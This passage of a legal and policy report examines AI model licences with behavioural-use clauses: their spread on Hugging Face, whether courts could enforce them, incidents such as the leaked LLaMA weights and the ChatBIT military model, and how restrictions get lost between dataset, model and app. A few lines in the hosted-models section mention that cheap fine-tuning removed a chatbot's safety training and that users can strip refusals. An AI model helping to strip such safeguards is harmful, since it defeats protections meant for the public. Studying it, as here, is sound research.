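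BigScience's clause bans medical advice, whereas a later standard version allows it if an outside body has accredited the system or a medical professional oversees it. The newer wording is better policy because it would let a clinic use a hospital's eye-scan model, but it is harder to check. A program would need the accreditation certificate or evidence that a medical professional reviewed the results.

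To check for military use, software could compare a user's name with a list of armed forces and defence companies. This would test who the user is rather than how they use the model, much as the DUO search treats a company and a commercial purpose as the same thing. It would block an army hospital that wanted help with appointments and miss a small contractor that wasn't on the list. People who know whether the model is guiding a weapon may be legally forbidden to tell anyone.

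### How many models carry the clauses

McDuff and colleagues (2024) examined the 174,163 models on Hugging Face that had a licence in January 2024. The number under RAIL licences had grown from 209 in September 2022 to 4,035 in January 2023 and 41,700 in January 2024, or 24% of those with a licence. Only Apache 2.0 was more common. A further 3,566 models used the Llama 2 licence, which also has behavioural-use clauses.

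Much of this growth comes from a few popular releases. Image generators were the most common type of model with these licences, which the researchers attribute to Stable Diffusion. Anyone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and shares the result has to keep the restrictions, so one developer's choice of licence can carry over to thousands of repositories. RAIL licences ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

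The 2025 study covered 1,704,180 models, of which almost 650,000 had licences. Of the licensed models, 12.1% had behavioural-use licences and 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. McDuff and colleagues present this as continued growth. The number of models with behavioural-use licences did nearly double from January 2024, to about 79,000 (12.1% of 650,000), but these licences' share of licensed models halved in little more than a year. Most models had no licence, so fewer than one in twenty of all the models on the site had behavioural-use clauses.

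The second half of the study looked at licences people wrote for themselves. McDuff and colleagues built a free online generator that combines 10 mandatory clauses with up to 15 optional ones. People used it to create 308 licences between March 2024 and May 2025, excluding obvious tests. The most common type restricted the work to research. More than half of the licences covered models, and nearly half covered source code.

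| Optional clause forbidding | Share of the 308 licences |
|---|---|
| Intentionally deceiving others, or hiding a system's known dangers | 25% |
| Defaming, disparaging, harassing or exploiting others | 24% |
| Breaking any law | 23% |
| Creating malware | 19% |
| Building military weapons | 17% |
| Military surveillance | 16% |
| Giving medical advice without human validation | 14% |
| Promoting violence or other activities that risk death or injury | 13% |

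The generator puts 10 mandatory clauses in every licence, so their 100% scores don't reflect users' choices. These clauses include bans on discrimination, on weapons or warfare, and on medical advice without accreditation or professional oversight. McDuff and colleagues suggest that people chose the optional clauses about injury and warfare less often because they struggled to imagine a text generator causing such harm. A simpler explanation for the optional military clauses is that every licence already included a mandatory one. With 308 licences, differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

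A licence that has been created may not be in use, although the researchers found some applied to projects ranging from whale detection to self-driving cars. Several of them helped to write or promote RAIL licences, so they are not neutral about the results. Their opinions don't affect the counts of Hugging Face tags, but probably do affect the description of a falling share as growing adoption.

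### Standard wording and tools for tracking use

For the 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues also collected 77 clauses from seven licences and found that they expressed 22 different restrictions. Small differences in wording can still matter. BigScience forbids users to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", while the corresponding clause for Llama 2 and 3 covers harassment, abuse, threats and bullying. A single false article that damages someone's reputation is clearly defamation but may not be bullying.

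The researchers recommend "standardized customization", in which developers choose clauses from a common list to suit their models. Four AI developers they interviewed had found it difficult to tailor licences on their own. One said the team lacked the expertise and resources for licensing. If every licence used the same wording for the same restriction, software could also recognise it and compare licences, much as DUO codes let software compare datasets. A developer who combined two restricted models could then find out automatically which set of restrictions was stricter.

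The generator stores each licence with a unique identifier, the chosen restrictions and the exact template version, which is most of what a program needs to read the clauses. The list of 25 clauses still needs editing, because two begin with almost the same words about activities that risk death or injury, and three overlap on defamation and harassment. McDuff and colleagues accept that the list may need revising.

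In 2025, McDuff and colleagues are more concerned that nobody can easily tell whether people follow the licences. Companies that use open-source software run scanners to find code under particular licences, but a scanner can show only that a product contains a restricted model, not what the product does to people. The researchers therefore propose better ways for the public to report violations, and techniques that identify which model produced an output. They warn that without such tools people may grow cynical about the licences and ignore them more often.

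Identifying marks in a model's output would work best for misuse that the public can see. If someone flooded a social network with false stories, a mark in the text could link the stories to a particular model, and a reader could report them. If an employer used a model to screen job applicants, outsiders would have nothing to scan, and rejected applicants might not know that a model was involved.

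### The open-source objection

Many open-source developers reject behavioural-use clauses on principle. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept licences that restrict use in particular fields, such as weapons development. The free software movement likewise treats the freedom to run a program for any purpose as fundamental.

The rule against use restrictions has practical advantages. A modern program may include hundreds of components, and if each author could forbid particular uses, anyone building the program would have to check every component's list. Some licences can't be combined. McDuff and colleagues note that a developer who uses code under the GPL, an open-source licence that requires derivatives to keep its terms, may be unable to put an OpenRAIL licence on the result. Vague clauses may also deter careful people more than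 malicious ones. A fraudster would ignore the licence, but a health charity might avoid the model because its lawyers can't tell whether a leaflet counts as medical advice.

BigCode acknowledges that its licence is not open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, but argues that a model's creators should do as much as they can to prevent harm while still sharing it. McDuff and colleagues add that, without behavioural-use clauses, developers who can't afford custom legal agreements would have to either release a model with no restrictions or not release it. They want the clauses to be optional.

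That reply was stronger in 2022, when a developer of a powerful model might well have kept it private. People who dislike a restriction can now often download a comparable model under the MIT or Apache licence, so the restriction prevents less harm than it would if the model were unique. It may still matter to developers who don't want their own work used for weapons, even if the weapons maker can find another model. Mitchell suspects that this is part of the licences' appeal, and writes that OpenRAIL-M "feels more acknowledgment than battle cry".

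Part of the dispute is about what to call these models. Companies benefit from calling a model open source, and users who rely on the label may not look for restrictions. Willison credits Moonshot for consistently describing Kimi K3 as "open weight" instead. That term is also contested. McDuff and colleagues, describing the Open Source Initiative's position, reserve it for models without any restrictions, which would exclude Kimi K3 because of its revenue conditions.

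## Whether behavioural-use clauses bind, and their enforcement record

Suppose the hospital publishes its eye-scan model under a licence that forbids using it to refuse anyone insurance. An insurer runs the weights on applicants' scans anyway and turns down those who show signs of diabetes. For the hospital to stop this in court, six things have to be true:

1. The hospital holds a legal right in the weights.
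2. The insurer accepted the licence terms.
3. The clause is definite enough for a judge to apply.
4. The hospital finds out about the breach.
5. A court would grant a remedy worth having.
6. The hospital wants to sue.

If each of these six had an independent 80% chance of being true, all six would hold about 26% of the time. This estimate is a little low because a contract can partly make up for a missing copyright, but a clause that looks sound in most respects can still fail.

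As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on a behavioural-use clause in a model licence, so lawyers have to argue from cases about software, databases and websites.

### Copyright in the weights

Responsible AI licences try to enforce ethical obligations through copyright, according to an analysis by Sonar, a company that makes code-checking software. This works for ordinary software because the copyright owner can attach conditions to the permission to copy, as *Jacobsen v. Katzer* confirmed. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, users need no permission to copy them, so the developer has nothing to attach its conditions to.

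In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, the fullest study of the question, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that American copyright law probably doesn't protect weights, partly because it protects only human authorship. The US Copyright Office asks whether a person had creative control over a work and "actually formed" its expressive elements, and it compares prompting an image generator to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Training a model looks similar, because the hospital picked the scans and the training method but a program set the millions of values in the file.

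Copyright does not cover processes or methods of operation, however they are written down. Model weights are numbers that a computer uses to, for example, turn a scan into a diagnosis, so they look more like a method than a text.

Developers can answer that courts already protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. The insurer would be copying the hospital's file number for number, as a software pirate copies a program. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of a program that a person wrote, and nobody wrote the weights. Their reply seems right as long as judges look for an author behind the individual numbers. A judge who gave more credit to the skill behind a training run might side with the developer, but patents, rather than copyright, normally protect skill in devising a method.

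A developer could look for copyright somewhere else in the system:

- **The training data.** A creative selection of material can have its own copyright, and the hospital's doctors chose and labelled the scans with some care. Most large developers have a weaker claim, since they start from whatever is available on the web. Either way, the insurer took the weights and not the scans, and a model is rarely similar enough to its dataset to count as an adaptation of it.
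- **Memorised text.** A developer could make a model memorise a passage that the developer owns, so that the weights contain a protected work. Henderson and Lemley call this technically dubious. It would also help the authors who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their books.
- **The software that runs the model.** Copyright probably covers this, but the insurer can load the same weights into a different program.

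Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who reach similar conclusions about weights in Canada and the EU.

### Falling back on a contract

A contract can be binding even if copyright doesn't protect the weights. American courts generally hold people to online terms if they had reasonable notice of them. Anyone who downloads Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official page has to click to accept the terms, so if the insurer got the weights this way, the hospital could probably show that the insurer agreed to them.

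Many people get models from sources other than the developer. Henderson and Lemley found a version of Stable Diffusion on a third-party site with no terms on the page, and users regularly re-upload models with the licence altered or missing. A court won't assume that someone agreed to terms just because a company published them. In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a web-scraping company, because Bright Data had collected public pages without logging in.

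Open-weight licences make this worse by inviting people to share the model. The insurer may have received the file from a student who accepted the terms, in which case the hospital's contract is with the student. The pass-on clause in BigScience's OpenRAIL-M licence is meant to solve this by requiring each distributor to impose the restrictions on the next user. Mitchell noticed that one of its key sentences requires distributors to make their users "comply" with the restrictions, but doesn't require users to agree to them. He would add "agree", because lawyers reliably recognise that word as signalling a contract.

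He cites a lawsuit over free software as relevant to whether outsiders could enforce such a clause. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, sued the television maker Vizio, arguing that a free-software licence entitled it, as a buyer of the televisions, to the source code. If courts accept arguments like this, an applicant whom the insurer rejected might claim that the hospital's clause was meant to benefit them.

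Even an insurer that clicked "I agree" has a possible defence in the United States. Contracts are a matter of state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law rights that amount to copyright under another name. Lawyers call this preemption. It can apply to material that copyright doesn't protect, since otherwise a company could use its terms of service to recreate a monopoly that Congress chose not to grant. Courts disagree about how far it goes:

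- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit upheld a ban on commercial use of a database. It reasoned that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, which binds everyone.
- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit threw out a claim that Google had broken a lyrics website's terms by copying its transcriptions. The site didn't own the lyrics, and its terms tried to control the same copying that copyright governs.
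- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge Alsup in California held that X could not use its terms to stop the scraping of public posts. X would have been running a private copyright system over posts that belonged to its users.

Behavioural-use clauses should do better than most terms under any of these approaches because they govern the purpose of a use rather than copying. The hospital would object to the insurer's decisions whether the insurer had made one copy of the weights or a hundred. Alsup accepted that state privacy laws fall outside preemption, and a clause against impersonating people protects a similar interest. Henderson and Lemley consider bans on training a competing model the most vulnerable to preemption because they closely resemble the terms in *Genius*. Clauses meant to protect the public may therefore be more enforceable than those that protect the developer's business.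 But they add that developers have more incentive to enforce the business terms, and that even clauses against harm would be at risk if other courts adopted Alsup's reasoning.

Other laws offer little help in enforcing these clauses. The US Supreme Court held in 2021 that someone with lawful access to a computer doesn't commit hacking merely by breaking the owner's rules about how to use it. An insurer that has downloaded a model already has access to all of it, so breaking the licence's use restrictions is unlikely to count as hacking. The law against bypassing technical locks is also of little use, because openly released weights have no lock.

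### Applying the clause and finding the breach

A clause that bars insurers from using a model to refuse people is easy to apply, because an insurer either did that or didn't. Many real clauses are much vaguer. Henderson and Lemley expect narrow, specific terms to have the best chance in court. They note that others, including the lawyer Kate Downing, had already questioned whether responsible-use terms can be enforced.

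A developer can also weaken a clear clause by ignoring it. Companies have banned unsupervised medical, financial and legal advice, but Henderson and Lemley report that their models readily gave all three when asked. A defendant could fairly argue that the developer never took the ban seriously.

Finding the breach is harder, which is why McDuff and colleagues want better tools for tracking compliance. In the public cases so far, people found out because the evidence was already available in a research paper, a code repository or a product that users could inspect. The insurer's decisions would not produce public evidence of this kind.

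### What a court could award, and who would ask

Even if the hospital proved a breach of contract, it would have to show what it had lost, because damages normally compensate the injured party. The hospital gave the model away, and the people harmed were the applicants, who had no contract with anyone. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, X had trouble showing injury from the copying of posts it didn't own, and a developer without copyright in its weights would have similar trouble.

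Copyright would help the hospital only to a limited extent. American courts can award statutory damages without proof of loss, but the amount is set per work. A model is probably one work, so the hospital could get at most $150,000 this way. It could seek the insurer's profits instead, but it would have to connect them to the model.

The more useful remedy is an order to stop. Some licences prepare for this. Meta can end a user's rights under the Llama licence for any breach and require the user to delete the model, according to ConductAtlas' analysis of the terms, *Llama Community License Agreement*. That could be more expensive than damages for a company that has built the model into its products, but it is no threat to an anonymous troll. Mitchell observes that developers who sue can recover only what the defendant has, which may be little more than a promise to stop, while their lawyers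 must be paid in cash.

Cost doesn't fully explain why no developer has sued to enforce these clauses. Some developers are among the largest companies in the world, and Henderson and Lemley think some lawyers would take the worst cases for free. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids harassment, and people have openly used the model to make sexual images of real people without their consent. As of 2024 no developer had gone to court over it. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make such images. He relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so he didn't need a licence or a copyright in the weights.

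Henderson and Lemley suggest that AI companies are wary of suing to enforce their licences because winning could hurt them as well as losing. Most of them trained their models on material from websites whose terms forbid scraping. A ruling that online terms bind all of a site's users would help those websites sue them, while a ruling the other way would show that their own licences are unenforceable. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* summarises a Business Insider report on this conflict, which said that Meta had used copyright to protect Llama while arguing against copyright claims by others. The hospital trained on its own patients' scans, so it wouldn't have this problem, but it would have a much smaller legal budget.

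### What the clauses do without a lawsuit

Supporters can reply that most contracts work without anyone suing. A large insurer's legal department reads licences before engineers use a model, and would rather choose another model than explain a breach later. Henderson and Lemley accept that terms may persuade corporate users in this way. They also cite research by the law professor Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, which found that people feel they should keep to a contract even if a court wouldn't enforce it. Mitchell agrees that a credible legal threat can be a good deterrent on its own, though mainly for people who can be found and held to account.

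Critics sometimes underrate this reply. Several uses these licences forbid, such as discriminatory hiring or medical advice without a doctor, are things established businesses might do, and businesses are the users most likely to have a lawyer check the terms. The reply is much weaker for harassers and fraudsters, who would ignore the licence.

Behavioural-use clauses can also deter people the developer has no reason to stop. The Llama 3.2 licence forbids users to circumvent safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research, but safety researchers have to circumvent these measures to find out how easily they fail. Henderson and Lemley worry that such terms deter honest researchers.

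A second defence is that clauses tell people what the developer considers wrong, whether or not a court would enforce them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a defence of OpenRAIL licences as a way to balance open access with responsible use. Governments have also begun to rely on the clauses. McDuff and colleagues report that PEReN, a French government centre that advises on digital regulation, prefers open models whose licences do "not allow unethical usage".

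California's AI Transparency Act requires the providers it covers to put hidden markers in the content their systems generate, and to require anyone who licenses a system to keep the markers working. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled them, it has 96 hours to revoke the licence. Henderson and Lemley call this a best-effort approach with little incentive to comply, because the contract terms may be unenforceable. Their criticism seems too strong here, since the Act itself requires a licensee to stop using the system after revocation, so that duty is statutory, unlike those in an ordinary behavioural-use clause.

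They would rather see legislators ban harmful uses directly, with public debate and enforcement. That is the better approach for uses such as non-consensual sexual images. But in the United States, the Constitution limits what the government can do about hate speech, so a private licence might be the only legal restriction available.

A third defence of these clauses is that a breach gives websites a reason to take a model down, which is quicker than suing. Meta tried this in 2023.

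### The leaked LLaMA weights

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers who agreed to a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that within about a week someone posted a link to the whole set on the forum 4chan, and users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta did not deny the leak, and told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*).

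On 20 March 2023, a contractor for Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice for a repository called llama-dl. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of copies, 403 repositories in all. The notice describes Meta as "the copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights" in the material (Meta, 2023). The "and/or" meant Meta didn't have to claim copyright in the weights. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, shared GitHub's message about one removal and warned users not to upload LLaMA weights.

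The removals were quick, but they depended on nobody challenging them. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, a user who thinks a removal was a mistake can object, and GitHub restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner has started legal action. A developer that won't sue can therefore have its removals reversed. Henderson and Lemley write that people began to contest Meta's requests, and that Meta eventually gave up as the model spread. By June, two US senators were complaining that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023).

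In its takedown notice, Meta objected to unauthorised copying and did not accuse anyone of using LLaMA to cause harm. Taking down a copy also doesn't stop people who already have one from using it. If an insurer had a hospital's model weights on its own servers, GitHub could delete every public copy without affecting the insurer's decisions.

Meta still uses notices of this kind. According to Techyon's *heretic has been served a legal notice by meta inc*, the Heretic Free Software Project had removed its altered Llama models from the repositories it controlled by May 2026, after receiving a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf.

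### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known apparent breach of a behavioural-use clause came to light in November 2024. The Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights on 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, which they meant to gather intelligence and help with operational decisions. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command.

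Meta's terms prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The facts would have been unusually easy to prove because the researchers had published them. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, said any use of the company's models by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, played down the project, calling 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data used to train most models.

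Pomfret and Pang do not report any legal action, and it is hard to think of one that would have worked, because an American judgment against an institute of the Chinese military would be almost impossible to enforce. The researchers may not even have accepted the clause. Pomfret and Pang call the base model Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the original LLaMA. Llama 2 and its licence followed in July. If the researchers used the original, they could have obtained a leaked copy without being shown any terms.

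ChatBIT wasn't the only example. Two researchers at a state-owned Chinese aviation company described using Llama 2 to train airborne electronic warfare strategies, and another paper described using Llama for "intelligence policing". Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, so the practical harm may have been small. The following July, RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, still described enforcing Meta's military ban as a challenge.

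Meta then updated its policy on military use to let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, according to Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta’s AI Technology for Military Purposes*. Since the licensor can make exceptions for users it approves of, a ban on military use may in practice apply only to some countries' armed forces.

### Cursor and Kimi

In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model. Users spotted references in it to Kimi, Moonshot AI's model family, and asked Cursor to explain. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the computing used for the finished model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

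The complaint was about attribution. According to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Kimi K2.5's licence had an attribution rule with the same user and revenue thresholds that Moonshot later used for Kimi K3.

The matter ended almost at once, when Moonshot congratulated Cursor on the launch and said that Cursor had access to the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The case shows that users can get a company to name its sources by embarrassing it publicly, at no legal cost to the developer. Because Moonshot didn't accuse Cursor of a breach, the case doesn't show that the attribution rule binds anyone.

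### Disputes over harm, copying and credit

The table sets out the main incidents, including one on a hosted service for comparison.

| Incident | What people objected to | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA copies on GitHub, 2023 | Unauthorised copying | GitHub processed a takedown of 403 repositories; the model kept spreading |
| Sexual images made with Stable Diffusion | Harmful use | No lawsuit by a developer as of 2024; a city attorney sued under other law |
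| ChatBIT, 2024 | Military use | Meta said the use was unauthorised |
| Composer 2, 2026 | Missing credit | Cursor named the base model |
| Altered Llama models, 2026 | Publication of the altered models | The project removed them from its repositories |
| Imitation of a US presidential candidate, 2024 | Breach of OpenAI's usage policies | OpenAI banned the account |

For downloadable models, disputes over copying and credit produced some results, but disputes over harmful use produced none attributable to a licence. The difference probably has less to do with the law than with evidence and money. Anyone can see a copied repository or a missing credit, and either is cheap to fix. The developer also benefits from having its name on a popular product or controlling who distributes its model. When someone uses a model to harass a stranger, the developer loses nothing directly and may prefer not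 to draw attention to the misuse.

This record is biased because it misses cases where a clause deterred misuse. If a hundred insurers had read the hospital's licence and decided against using the model, nobody would have written an article about it. Private warnings that led a company to stop would also be missing. The incidents can show that developers rarely take public action to enforce clauses against harm, but not how often companies obey them.

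### Models that stay on the developer's servers

OpenAI's case was different because the user needed continued access to its service. In January 2024, a political committee supporting Dean Phillips, a candidate for the US presidency, used OpenAI's technology to build a chatbot that imitated him for voters. OpenAI cited its usage policies and closed the developer's account, without having to establish copyright in the weights, prove a loss or go to court.

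If the hospital had offered its eye-scan model as an online service, it could cut off the insurer's access. It would still need a clear rule, knowledge of the breach and a willingness to lose a customer, but it would have a record of every scan the insurer submitted. If the insurer then broke through the login to get back in, the hospital would also have a much stronger legal claim, since courts have long experience with people who bypass passwords.

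Terms are also hard to enforce on hosted models. Providers must monitor use to enforce them, which may mean reading confidential material, and Henderson and Lemley found it unclear how much monitoring took place. Built-in refusals don't make up for this, because users can remove them. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which less than a dollar spent on OpenAI's own customisation service removed ChatGPT's safety training. A banned user can also try again under another name, and in October 2024 people could use a version of ChatGPT without logging in, so OpenAI had no account to ban.

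The power to ban users can also suppress legitimate work. OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning. While researchers were testing whether Midjourney's image generator produced infringing images, the company's terms threatened to recover money from users who infringed someone's copyright. Midjourney dropped the wording after the researchers complained. A company can close an account in minutes without asking a court whether the user did anything wrong, so a ban is an effective penalty but easy to misuse.

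## How restrictions are lost between dataset, model and product

Most AI products are the work of several groups. One collects a dataset, another trains a model on it, a third fine-tunes the model, and a fourth builds it into an app. Each group chooses the terms for what it passes on, so a condition on the dataset reaches the app's users only if every later group keeps it.

### Three datasets and one app

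Suppose a start-up trains a language model on three sets of text:

- Patient-education articles under the Creative Commons licence BY-NC-SA (non-commercial and share-alike).
- Doctors' notes from a hospital, with the DUO code for diabetes research only. The start-up signed an agreement to respect the code.
- Government health leaflets in the public domain, with no conditions.

The start-up then fine-tunes the model on questions from its own customers and sells it in an app that gives general health advice.

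Under one rule, the strictest condition carries over to the app. The articles can be used for any non-commercial purpose, the notes for any diabetes research, and the leaflets for anything, so only non-commercial diabetes research fits all three. The app is commercial and isn't research, so the rule doesn't permit it. Fine-tuning on new data can add conditions but can't remove existing ones.

Under this rule the start-up can't even give the model away. Share-alike requires it to publish the model under BY-NC-SA, which would let anyone use it for any non-commercial purpose, not only diabetes research. Adding "diabetes research only" would break the licence on the articles, which forbids extra restrictions. Neither condition is simply stricter than the other, because the licence on the articles requires something that the terms on the notes prohibit.

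Under the rival rule, the condition ends once the model is trained. The start-up may then license the model however it likes and sell the app. The hospital could still complain that training on its notes was not diabetes research, but the model would remain unrestricted.

| Step | The strictest condition carries over | Training ends the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Using the first model in-house | Non-commercial diabetes research only | Any use |
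| Publishing the first model | Impossible without breaking a condition | Any licence |
| Using the fine-tuned model in-house | Non-commercial diabetes research only | Any use |
| Selling the health app | Not allowed | Allowed |

If the start-up had begun with somebody else's model, that model's licence could apply to the app under either rule, because the second rule concerns only data. BigScience's pass-on clause, for example, would extend the licence's ban on medical advice to the app.

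### Who argues for each rule

Developers often rely on fair use for the step from dataset to model, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026). If fair use does cover that step, the start-up can ignore the BY-NC-SA conditions. Advocate General Szpunar's view of the EU's text and data mining exception would have a similar result for works whose owners have not opted out. It would also be strange if one non-commercial page, among the billions a large model learns from, decided what people could do with the whole model.

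The hospital's condition comes from a contract, though, so fair use doesn't remove it. If the agreement covers models, then in a country with a broad copyright exception, the conditions on the articles would probably lapse while the condition on the notes would still apply. The start-up could then sell the model for diabetes research but not as a general health adviser.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* that conditions should carry over from dataset to model. They treat a non-commercial restriction on a dataset as also applying to a model trained on it, so a developer who wants to sell a product has to choose a different model. Rebecca Slaughter, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, made a moral case for a similar result. In an article quoted in Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms*, she and her co-authors wrote that companies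 that collect data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm developed with it.

The case for carrying conditions over is much stronger for the doctors' notes than for the articles, because the patients agreed to a particular purpose and a model that memorised part of a note could reveal it to strangers.

### Measuring what gets lost

Developers can follow either rule only if they know which conditions came with their data. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an early large audit of these conditions, traced the sources and licence conditions of 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used fine-tuning collections, with guidance from legal and AI experts. According to the summary by Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, many datasets had no explicit licence, and hosting platforms sometimes listed data under more permissive terms than its creators had intended. The project also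 released a tool that lets developers filter datasets by source and licence conditions.

Datasets on Hugging Face lack licences even more often than models do. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) reported that 72% of dataset repositories had none. In April 2025, Jewitt and colleagues found licences on 25% of datasets, so about 75% had none.

A 2025 study traced licences from 364,917 datasets through 1,627,519 models to 136,375 GitHub projects. It used Hugging Face tags to link models to the datasets behind them. To link models to projects, it searched GitHub for Python files that named any of 9,112 popular models and checked that the code loaded the model. It then compared the licences at the two ends of each link.

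By their rules, 35.5% of the links from a model to an application (128,568 of 362,424) broke the model's licence, nearly always because a permissive licence had replaced a restrictive one. The researchers also ran the same links through two older sets of compatibility rules, with very different results:

| Step | Rules by Jewitt and colleagues | EU licensing assistant | Rules from an earlier academic study |
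|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to application | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

Most of the gap in the middle row comes from applications with a permissive licence that use a model with an AI-specific licence. This combination accounts for 109,214 of the 128,568 conflicts. Without it, the rate would be about 5%, close to the EU tool's figure. Jewitt and colleagues consider their rules more accurate because the older rules ignore the conditions in AI licences.

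These cases may not be breaches. The applications load a model by name and usually download its weights when they run. An MIT licence on such a program covers the programmer's own code, not the model. But someone who reads only that licence won't learn that the model forbids, say, medical advice. Only 0.4% of the applications that used models with AI-specific licences kept a licence of that kind. The 35.5% is therefore a better measure of how often restrictions are no longer visible to users than of how often developers break them.

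The 17.5% figure depends on whether a dataset's license conditions carry over to models trained on it. The most common conflict in that figure is a permissively licensed model trained on a share-alike dataset, which is a violation only if the model counts as an adaptation of the dataset.

Restrictions can also be lost when people adapt one model into another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models on Hugging Face, put licences in an order that matches the direction of 84% of the licence changes between a model and its descendants. Seven of the first eight licences were versions of OpenRAIL or of the company licences for Llama and Google's Gemma models, and the changes ran from these towards open-source licences. An adapted OpenRAIL model should still carry the use restrictions, but users can't tell from an "Apache 2.0" tag that any exist.

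*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) compared the terms of neighbouring components in applications built on language models and found an even higher conflict rate of 52%, or 35,726 cases. The most common conflicts between applications and models included an Apache-licensed application using a model with no licence, and an unlicensed application using an MIT model. Neither involves someone removing a use restriction, so the 52% rate is not an estimate of how often that happens.

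### Software that computes conflicts

Several tools try to automate the start-up's calculation. ModelGo takes the declared licence of each component and a graph of which component went into which, and reports the conflicts. SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a software bill of materials, a list of components with their licences and origins. Their developers have been extending both to cover AI models, and SPDX's AI profiles can also record datasets and how they relate to models. These formats specify what to record, and a checker such as ModelGo needs that information.

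LicenseRec, the prototype from the 2025 drift study, works in three steps:

1. It sorts hundreds of licences into categories such as permissive, share-alike and non-commercial.
2. It looks up each pair of linked components in a table of compatible licences. The table combines an existing one for open-source software, Creative Commons' own compatibility rules, and the conditions that the researchers found in AI licences.
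3. If a pair conflicts, it looks for licences that are compatible with everything upstream and suggests the most popular ones.

It found a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications and 78.0% of those between datasets and models. That leaves 22% of the dataset conflicts without a solution, although the paper gives 14.2% elsewhere. Even where a compatible licence exists, switching to it may not be practical. The fix for an MIT model trained on share-alike text is to put the model under share-alike terms, which a company that wants to keep its product proprietary won't do.

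For the start-up's model, the tool would match the articles with the leaflets and suggest BY-NC-SA. But it has no category for a consent code, so the doctors' notes would count as "unknown". The study left links with unknown licences out of its conflict rates. The start-up would receive advice to publish a model built on the notes for any non-commercial use, which the hospital had ruled out.

A wrong label is more dangerous because it is harder to notice. If someone had copied the articles to another page and tagged them MIT, LicenseRec would find no conflict with the start-up selling the app. Jewitt and colleagues accept that their tool can't correct errors in the tags it reads. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues say that ModelGo and the ingredients lists also depend on licence information being present and reliable.

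The same group assembled 152,246 models for the 2026 audit but could link only 39,942 of them (26%) to a named training dataset. For the rest, a conflict checker would have no data licence to examine. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) describes a newer tool that combines licence checks with a map of where each model came from. The paper adds that some dependencies are implicit, as when one model takes over what another has learned.

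Checking the licence text instead of the tag often fails because datasets and models rarely include the text. The 2026 audit examined 28,724 chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had permissive labels. It found that 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked the full text of the licence they named, while 74.2% of the applications on GitHub included both the licence text and a copyright notice. Where a model came with proper notices, only 5.75% of the applications built on it kept them.

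Jewitt and colleagues warn that a missing license text can leave users without valid permission. That risk seems small if the owner chose the MIT label, since the owner would have little reason to sue over a text they forgot to include. The larger risk is that the person who added the label wasn't the owner. But a tool that required full documentation would reject nearly every dataset and model in the audit, including those whose owners are happy to share them.

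### NIH's rule for generative models

In *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), NIH said it considers a generative model developed with controlled-access data, including the model's parameters, to be a data derivative. The agreement that approved users sign already restricts derivatives, so those restrictions also apply to the model. Researchers may still train generative models if NIH has approved the use, but they may share them only with collaborators who are also approved users. They may not keep the model when the project closes, although they can ask to renew the project. Typing controlled data into a public chatbot also breaks the agreement.

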